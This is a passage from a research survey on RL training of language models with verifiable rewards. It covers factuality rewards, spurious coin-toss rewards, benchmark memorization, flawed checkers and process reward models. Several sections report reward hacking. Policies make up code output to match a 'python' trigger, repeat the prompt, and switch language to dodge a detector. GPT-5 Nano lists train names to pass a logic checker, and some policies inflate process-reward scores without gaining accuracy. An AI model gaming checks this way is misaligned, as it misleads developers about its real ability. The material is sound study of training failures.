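$$r = \kappa R_{\text{recall}} + \gamma R_{\text{precision}} + \mu R_{\text{truth}} + 0.1 R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{length}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. If an answer states six of ten checklist facts correctly, gets one wrong and omits three, its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 6/7. The truth term averages a trained model's scores for all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The other terms reward general quality, limit length and check that the reasoning and answer are in the required format.

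To see what each reward term does, Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-14B with different weights on the terms. The recall and precision columns come from LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers about Wikipedia topics. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on Factory, a set of difficult prompts.

| Weights for recall, precision, truth | FActScore | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
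|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 55.7% | 0.695 | 0.490 | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 0.679 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 15.3% |

A developer who selected by FActScore alone would choose the model in the last row, whose answers the judge rated lowest. Removing the recall term caused most of the drop in the judge's ratings. The researchers prefer the model in the fourth row, which keeps recall slightly above its starting value and improves precision by about 12 points.

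Rewarding the number of claims has a similar effect. Starting from a distilled reasoning model, GRPO with FActScore as the factuality reward raised LongWiki precision from 0.532 to 0.647 but lowered recall from 0.503 to 0.472. Adding the number of claims to the reward raised recall to 0.616, with precision at 0.568. The win rate on Factory rose from 30.2% to 61.5%. The detail term in the reward by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues serves the same purpose, and their relevance term discourages true statements that don't answer the question.

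Li and colleagues used retrieval in their tests but not in their training rewards. The tests are still only partly independent of the rewards, because the truth model's labels came from Wikipedia verdicts and FActScore also checks claims against Wikipedia.

Jhaveri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write clinical notes, using their DocLens reward, which also counts recall, and sampling three notes per conversation. On held-out conversations, precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%. On ACI-Bench, a separate dataset, F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.788.

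DocLens supplied both the reward and these results. The researchers also used GPT-5 to compare the notes on ACI-Bench. GPT-5 chose the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, but its choices were almost evenly split on factuality. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists factuality among the gains, and GPT-5 did count fewer hallucinated statements in the trained model's notes. The independent evidence is stronger for completeness than for accuracy, and it comes from a language model rather than clinicians.

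### Binary or continuous rewards

Researchers disagree about whether to reward partly accurate answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reward them using a continuous score. Chen, Asai and colleagues instead use a binary contradiction check, which gives partly accurate answers no reward, and present it as a way to reduce hallucinations without sacrificing other skills.

Luo and colleagues compared the two rewards by training five models with each, using GRPO. The table averages results over five benchmarks that require long answers. The scores come from VeriScore, run on GPT-5. For recall, the target number of claims was the median number of supported claims in the models' answers.

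| Model | F1 before | F1, continuous | F1, binary | Precision before | Precision, continuous | Precision, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

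F1 never differs by more than 0.7 points between the binary and continuous rewards, and neither reward is consistently better. The binary reward's largest lead in precision is on Qwen3-8B and comes almost entirely from Factory, where recall is 11 points lower than with the continuous reward.

Neither reward clearly reduced the share of unsupported claims. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 rose by more than 6 points under both because its recall rose from 67.7 to about 81, while its precision hardly changed. The trained models stated more supported facts, but also more unsupported ones. On Factory, Llama's precision fell from 58.9 to about 50 under both rewards.

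The near tie is evidence for the binary reward, because VeriScore is closely related to the scorer behind the continuous reward and the test should therefore favour the continuous reward. But these averages measure only the factuality of long answers, so they don't show whether the binary reward better preserves other skills.

The continuous reward has an advantage on long or difficult answers, where a perfect completion may be too rare to provide a signal. Suppose each claim has an independent 90% chance of avoiding contradiction. With ten claims per answer, all eight completions in a group contain at least one contradiction about 3% of the time. With thirty claims, that rises to 71%. A continuous score can still rank these completions. The weight experiments by Li and colleagues also support continuous rewards, which let a developer trade precision against recall in small steps.

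A reward can combine a cut-off with a continuous score. In one version of the clinical experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues set the reward to zero for notes with an F1 below 0.6 and kept the continuous score for the rest. The model reached an F1 of 0.780 after two passes through the data, compared with 0.782 after three passes without the cut-off.

A supervised method by Luo and colleagues improved precision far more than either GRPO reward did. It uses VeriScore to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 to rewrite the answer using only the reliable steps. The policy then learns to write both the labels and the rewritten answer. For Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8, while recall fell from 79.4 to 73.1. The labels and the test scores both came from VeriScore, so the result needs an independent check. Still, it suggests that these models can learn to be more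 precise than the small gains from the two GRPO rewards would indicate.

### Checking facts inside the reasoning

Other rewards check the statements in the chain of thought, because a model can reach a correct final answer from invented facts. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) score each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

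Li and Ng's method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), also changes the advantages of individual sentences. If a completion has an advantage of −1, a sentence that the evidence supports gets +1 instead. If a completion has a positive advantage, a sentence that the evidence contradicts gets the same advantage with a negative sign. A supported sentence in a failed completion therefore becomes more likely. The rule could reinforce true but irrelevant sentences, although Li and Ng found that completions from FSPO were about as long as those from ordinary GRPO.

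The training data combined 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence. The table shows three models' results on tests that did not use the training verifier.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

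These gains are large, but some of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable verdict rather than from sentence checking. HaluEval-QA requires the model to pick the correct one of two answers, so random guessing would score 50%, yet all three models started below that. Comparing FSPO with GRPO on the same data is fairer. For the Qwen base model, FSPO beat both GRPO with only the answer reward and GRPO with the factuality score added but no changes to sentence advantages.

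In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) reward a model for the share of atomic facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. They add this to a format reward of 1 or −1 and an answer reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Without the factual term, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being correct is above two thirds.

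After training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave wrong answers to 57.7% of 300 SimpleQA questions, down from 78.0%. The number of correct answers stayed at five, so the model replaced wrong answers with refusals. It still attempted far too many questions, since fewer than 3% of its attempts were correct.

The ablation below shows which parts of the reward produced these results. Chinese SimpleQA tests whether the behaviour transfers to Chinese, since the knowledge base was mainly in English.

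| Reward | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA refused | Chinese SimpleQA wrong | Chinese SimpleQA refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% | 74.3% | 20.0% |
| Format + facts | 80.7% | 17.3% | 75.3% | 17.3% |
| Format + answer | 60.7% | 37.3% | 41.0% | 55.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 40.7% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| All three, refusal = −1 | 78.7% | 20.3% | 84.3% | 8.7% |

Without the answer reward, the factual term made wrong answers more common. A completion can earn reward from that term by stating supported facts before giving a wrong answer, and nothing in the reward favours a refusal. Most of the improvement came from the answer reward, since adding the factual term to it reduced errors by 3 points on SimpleQA but increased them by 17 points on Chinese SimpleQA.

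Giving refusals the same −1 as wrong answers lowered the confidence threshold for answering to zero and undid the improvement. Refusals rose at first, perhaps because of the penalty for errors, and then fell as the policy learned that guessing could never score worse than refusing.

Ren and colleagues also trained this model with the three-valued reward from Wei and colleagues. The model was then wrong on 50.7% of SimpleQA questions, averaged over five sampled answers per question, compared with 48.3% with their full reward and 62.5% before training. On Chinese SimpleQA, the figures were 30.5%, 28.1% and 60.3%, in the same order. For this model, checking every fact in the reasoning was only slightly better than a reward based on the final answer alone. The difference was larger for Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, which was wrong on 40.2% of SimpleQA questions with the full reward and 49.1% with the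 three-valued one.

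## What happens when models are trained on mathematical correctness

Correctness rewards usually raise scores on mathematics benchmarks. A higher score may mean that the policy has become better at mathematics, or only that it has learned to put its answer where the checker reads it. On one well-known benchmark, scores rose sharply even when the rewards were random. To separate these effects, an experiment needs control rewards that don't depend on correctness and a simpler training method that uses the same checker.

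### GRPO against fine-tuning on correct answers

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) made both comparisons on computer-generated counting problems. In each problem, the model must apply filters and transformations in turn to a range of integers, then give one number, such as the sum or median of what remains. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base by updating only small add-on weight matrices.

The simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples many completions from the untrained model, discards those with wrong answers, and runs supervised training on the rest. An iterated version does this in three rounds, sampling new completions from the latest model each time. Chaudhry tuned the single-round method with 27 trial runs and used an existing GRPO recipe without tuning it.

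Both methods were run on 100 easy problems, on 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and on a curated subset of the mixed problems, made up of the 73 that the untrained model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. Two control runs used GRPO on the mixed problems with rewards that ignored correctness. One set the reward for each completion by coin toss, and the other rewarded any completion that stated a final answer within the length limit.

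The table shows accuracy when the model always writes its most probable next token. Problems in the harder set have wider ranges and more steps than any training problem. The figures for the untrained model and the two controls come from one run each, and the others are averages of three runs.

| Training | Problems | Test accuracy | Accuracy, harder set | Cut off at length limit, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
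| None | – | 67.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuning | Easy | 65.9% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning | Mixed | 69.6% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| Fine-tuning | Curated | 66.9% | 28.5% | 14.8% |
| Iterated fine-tuning | Curated | 70.1% | 28.8% | 15.0% |
| GRPO | Easy | 74.3% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| GRPO | Mixed | 78.8% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| GRPO | Curated | 77.8% | 31.5% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, format reward | Mixed | 63.7% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
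| GRPO, coin-toss reward | Mixed | 47.7% | 22.0% | 7.5% |

On the test problems, GRPO beat single-round fine-tuning by 8.4 to 10.9 points. GRPO would still lead if every completion that hit the length limit were counted as correct for fine-tuning and wrong for GRPO. On the harder set, GRPO's completions hit the limit too often for a reliable comparison.

Neither control reproduced the gain. But when Chaudhry sampled answers at random instead of taking the most probable tokens, the format reward raised average accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. If a study reported only sampled accuracy and had no format control, readers could easily mistake this increase for better mathematical ability.

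Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. GRPO on the mixed set raised accuracy on the hard test problems from 29.0% to 58.0%, while single-round fine-tuning reached at most 29.7%. One reason for the gap is that correct completions come mostly from easy problems. Of the 7,961 correct completions that the fine-tuning kept from the mixed set, only 595 answered hard problems. GRPO's updates shifted toward problems the policy had not yet mastered, as the share of tied groups on the mixed set rose from under 30% early in training to more than 60% at the end.

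Iterated fine-tuning narrowed the 10.9-point gap on the curated problems by 3.2 points. Chaudhry notes that fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO in other studies, where it drew fresh completions at every iteration. The result therefore favours GRPO over this fine-tuning recipe, but not over filtered fine-tuning in general.

### Whether the reward teaches or only sharpens

In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve at least once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 98.0% of 100 test problems and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. This is weak evidence about whether GRPO adds new abilities, because there were only two problems the untrained model had not already solved.

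Pass@k at a large *k* changes little as a model becomes more reliable. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@64 of 96%. If training raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 75 points and pass@64 by less than 4. If training also eliminates a rare method that some other problem requires, pass@64 can fall while pass@1 improves.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than their base models when *k* was small and worse when *k* was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve.

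Later results suggest that the limit depends on the model and the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on sums of long decimals with an error-free checker. Pass@16 fell from 93.8% to 91.0% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but rose from 81.0% to 96.2% for OLMo3-7B. Sharpening alone can still raise pass@1 substantially. Before any training, lowering Qwen's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6, which favours its more probable tokens, raised pass@1 from 20.6% to 53.3%.

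Researchers have also responded to Yue and colleagues by training models for longer. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reports that its trained model solved problems that the base model missed even with extensive sampling. Such results are hard to interpret because nobody fully knows what is in a commercial model's pretraining data.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar. The grammar's rules replace short strings with single symbols, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model has to reduce a long string to one symbol, and GRPO rewards only a well-formed solution with the right final symbol. Completions are limited to 256 tokens, which is too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

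The pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems on the two hardest of five levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After GRPO, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combine rules, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

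Fine-tuning on correct answers found some valid shortcuts too, but it also reinforced many invalid ones. The formula for the advantage explains the difference. Suppose a step appears in $k^+$ of a group's *n* successful completions and $k^-$ of its $G-n$ failures. Adding up the advantages of the completions that contain it gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successful completions and five of six failed ones, GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Fine-tuning on the successful completions instead trains the model to reproduce them in full, including the shortcut.

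The models built these shortcuts from components they had learned in pretraining. Abdulsalam and colleagues made reduction steps follow one another less often in the pretraining data while keeping their overall share the same, and far fewer shortcuts emerged.

Qwen3-4B first learned to simplify logic circuits from supervised training that showed it only how to remove one gate at a time. After this training, it rarely solved circuits too long for its token limit, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

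This contradicts the strict view that GRPO only reweights complete solutions the model already produces. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a skill rewarded on an easier problem can enable it to solve a harder one. The evidence for new abilities is still narrow, because the harder problems were unsolvable within the token limit and the models learned to combine steps they already knew.

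### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that should have taught it nothing about mathematics. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points with rewards decided by coin toss, 13.8 points with rewards for format and 24.1 points with rewards for matching incorrect answers. With rewards for correct answers, it rose by 29.1 points.

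The gain from a coin-toss reward is surprising because this reward has a *J* of 0, and the theory of random errors predicts only drift at that value. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models trained the same way gained little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain also disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Part of the gain may reflect a low starting score. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that researchers who claim better reasoning should at least show that the trained model beats the original model when the original is given a standard good prompt.

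### Clipping and code-like reasoning

Shao and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO's clipping reinforces the model's existing tendencies. With a clipping range of 0.2, when the random reward favours a completion, clipping stops rewarding increases for a token with a probability of 0.01 once it reaches 0.012. It never limits a token with a probability of 0.9, because the limit would be 1.08. When the random reward counts against the completion, clipping removes the incentive for further decreases at 0.008 for the rare token and 0.72 for the common one. The common token can therefore receive its full upward push but only part of its downward push, so random rewards no longer cancel out.

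Qwen2.5-Math has a habit of solving problems in Python-like code without running it. It did this in 65% of its solutions before training and in more than 90% after training on spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards* reports that these solutions were correct more often than the model's other solutions, so using code more often would raise accuracy. Llama and OLMo2 did not share this useful habit, which would explain why they did not improve.

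Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. They derived upper limits on its effect and concluded that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the policy more deterministic, but this alone does not make it more accurate.

Chaudhry's coin-toss run can't distinguish between the clipping and memorization explanations, because both predict no gain here. The run made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and it used new counting problems rather than a benchmark the model might have memorized. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%.

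### Memorized test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. From this partial text, the model reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

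Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, which generates long arithmetic expressions, to test rewards on problems that no model could have memorized. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Assigning rewards by coin toss made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

Wu and colleagues also found that the chat template, the standard markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, sharply lowered the base model's initial accuracy on MATH-500. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy that the model had without the template.

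There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorized MATH-500, but weaker evidence that memorization caused the gains from coin-toss rewards, because RandomCalculation also tests a different type of problem. A habit that helps with word problems or algebra may not help with long decimal arithmetic.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization in a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on spurious rewards. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret the pattern in Qwen as a sign that the model was recalling answers instead of working them out.

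Yan and colleagues then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, and Llama showed no similar pattern. They could strengthen or weaken the gain on contaminated benchmarks by rescaling certain neurons in layers 18 to 20.

These interventions show that the layers affect the gain, but they don't prove that the gain comes from memory. The study counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had learned a better format. Yan and colleagues suggest this explanation for a small gain on LiveMathBench, where mostly the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

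### Model strength and reachability

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, so they reject an explanation that applies only to Qwen-Math. They argue that stronger models are more likely to improve because they produce fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce. Their experiments relied mainly on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from Qwen's developer, so the Llama results are more useful evidence against memorization than the QwQ results.

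Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested model strength more directly with two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The earlier one came from the end of general pretraining, and the later one had also seen 5 billion tokens of a mixture with more high-quality and task-focused text. They collected completions from each checkpoint, assigned coin-toss rewards and trained both checkpoints on the same data. They then tested the models on newly generated grade-school problems. Each row of the table summarizes 16 runs.

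| Source of completions | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more than the earlier one from the same completions and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain the difference. Memorized questions can't explain it either, because the problems were synthetic.

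Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to reachability, which they define as the highest expected performance that further training can achieve from a given checkpoint, within a fixed budget and set of methods. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, coin-toss training raised a later checkpoint's accuracy from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction apparently prompted mathematical behaviour that training could strengthen even without a real question.

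Reachability describes how far a model can improve, but not which internal change produces the improvement. Judging random rewards by their best runs also overstates their effect. A developer can identify the run that reached 80% only by checking its answers, which reintroduces the information about correctness that the random reward was supposed to exclude. A developer who picked one of those 16 runs at random would expect a gain of 4.5 points.

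These results have more than one explanation. Memorization and the chat template account for much of the well-known gain on MATH-500. The OLMo experiments show that smaller average gains can occur without leaked questions, probably because training brings out skills the model already has but rarely uses. Neither finding means that a random reward is useful. A developer who sees a large gain from a correctness reward still needs to train with random rewards for comparison and test on new problems to find out how much of the gain came from rewarding correctness.

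### Errors that delay, stall or destroy training

Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to the checker in an experiment with sums of long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, for 500 steps with groups of four, and report similar results with Dr. GRPO. The table shows pass@1 on new problems.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
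|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
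| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory predicts. They still lowered OLMo's accuracy by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps, and a developer with a fixed budget would have to accept that loss.

Systematic false negatives did less harm than their frequency suggests, because the policies learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer recognized the text as English. Both then improved at arithmetic, but their answers would have been of little use to an English speaker.

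The results for "Certainly" and "python" differ because each word led the policy to approach problems differently. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then solved most problems properly. When it was "python", the policy wrote a program, never ran it, and made up the output. Code-like reasoning was associated with correct answers in Qwen2.5-Math, but here it replaced the calculation.

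Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that completions containing the trigger would receive from an error-free checker. A positive value means these completions are more accurate than the others for the same problem. The table shows four training runs in which the checker accepted any completion containing a certain phrase.

| Phrase | Completions with it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
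|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative value ruined performance. In the first run, the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contains "reason step by", instead of answering. A rarer phrase with a similar value barely hurt performance, because correct solutions without it became common faster. Phrases with positive values became more common along with correct solutions, until nearly every completion earned the reward and learning stalled.

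The harm from a flaw in the checker can therefore depend on the policy being trained. The flaw that ruined the two base models had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, because that model never wrote "python" during training.

A checker with a lower error rate before training can also produce a worse policy. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse final policies, probably because its reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

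When learning had stalled, using an error-free checker on one step in ten was enough to restore most of the lost progress. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policies kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted everything and gave no signal, so only the steps that used the error-free checker guided training.

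Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and found the same pattern. But the errors were artificial, and real checkers may have several interacting flaws.

### Gaming a deterministic logic checker

A checker can run without mistakes and still test the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule on the listed trains, so a model can pass without finding any pattern by stating that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

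To detect answers that list train names instead of stating a rule, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and ran the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 Nano passed the original check with such shortcuts on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 Mini did so on 59 with high reasoning effort and on none with low effort, and the full GPT-5 did so on one. Some of the lists looked like rules but named particular cars.

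GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never used these shortcuts. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to training with verifiable rewards, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models trained with verifiable rewards didn't use the shortcuts either. Olmo 3.1, which received more of this training than its 32-billion-parameter predecessor, used them on 13 of 1,000 puzzles.

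A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles, one with the original check and the other with the renamed trains. With the original check, the reward kept rising after about step 250, but performance on the renamed version levelled off. By step 500, the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. In the run with renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run per checker, but the results clearly show the loophole and that renaming the trains closes it.

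### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors affects training more than their frequency, which resolves several apparent contradictions. In one study, reversing the rewards for a random 40% of questions reduced Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, wrong answer keys did lasting damage because they contained the model's own typical mistakes and so rewarded them consistently, which random errors don't do. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

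Some supposedly wrong answer keys are actually correct. In one set built from a model's rejected answers, 16.4% were correct, because the original keys were incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Some of the gains from "incorrect" rewards may therefore come from correct answers.

Errors can also become more systematic during training. If a developer has no answer key, the reward can compare each completion with the group's most common answer. At the start of one run, only 37% of these majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched an incorrect majority answer. As a policy becomes more consistent, its completions more often give the same wrong answer. In another run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

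The frequency of errors still matters for some models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level of error (*J* = 0.4). Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of results across studies because the models, budgets and checkers differ too much to compare their size.

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train models above 32 billion parameters. Many also report results on benchmarks that Qwen2.5 may have memorized, such as MATH-500. The Olmo runs by Helff and colleagues are a rare exception.

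## What happens when the chain of thought itself is rewarded

A reward based only on the final answer does not distinguish sound steps from faulty ones. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model grade every step of 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were right. A reward for the reasoning could treat right and wrong steps differently, but it also gives the policy more ways to influence the scorer.

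### Format and length

Xie and colleagues' own reward gives a weight of 0.1 to format, which requires numbered steps and a boxed answer, and 0.9 to correctness. Under ordinary GRPO, even a weight this small can dominate. If all eight completions in a group are wrong and one lacks its step headings, seven earn 0.1 and one earns 0. Normalization turns these rewards into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same values they would have if format were the whole reward. Once every completion follows the format, the term has no further effect.

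Chaudhry's control run with a format reward showed that better formatting does not imply better reasoning. Policies can also learn a format without a separate format reward if the answer checker depends on it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies learned to append a boxed answer to pass Math-Verify.

A length penalty lowers the reward of long completions. If all the completions in a group are correct, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and normalization makes the penalty as strong as a correctness reward. If all of them are wrong, the penalty reinforces the shortest one, unless the developer applies it only to correct completions.

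Liu and colleagues tried a penalty for overlong answers on a Qwen3-8B model they had already trained with SCOPE-RL's sub-question rewards. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 65.9% to 59.8%, while the average completion shrank only from 6,948 tokens to 6,424. Instructing the same model to be concise, with no further training, worked better than the penalty on both measures, with 62.5% accuracy and an average of 4,115 tokens.

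According to Gupta and Joshi, penalizing completions that hit the length limit adds noise to the reward, since sound reasoning can lose reward just because it was cut off. Leaving these completions out of the update helps when the limit is short, but not when it is long.

### From step scores to advantages

GRPO normally needs a single reward for each completion, which developers can get from a process reward model by multiplying its step scores or taking the lowest one. The product is 0.60 for ten steps that each score 0.95 but 0.90 for two such steps, so a policy can raise its reward by merging steps. If the reward is the lowest score, a single scoring mistake can determine it, and a completion that makes no claims has the least risk of a low score.

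Each step can also get its own advantage. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) adds up the scores from each step to the end of the completion, then subtracts the mean of these sums across all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step therefore also gets credit for the steps that follow it.

If all the scores are positive, earlier steps tend to get larger advantages because their sums include more steps. In a group of identical four-step solutions whose steps all score 0.5, the first step has an advantage of +1.34 and the last one −1.34, although all the steps are equally good. The process-reward variant in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the scores before adding them up, so it would give every step here an advantage of zero.

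### What policies learn from a process reward model

Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models with the product of the step scores as the only reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.16% of GSM8K, compared with 71.11% when trained on final answers. The 7-billion-parameter model did almost as well with step scores (92.00%) as with final answers (92.33%), perhaps because it was already writing enough good solutions to earn high scores legitimately.

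In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, again with only a process reward. When a Skywork model did the scoring, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

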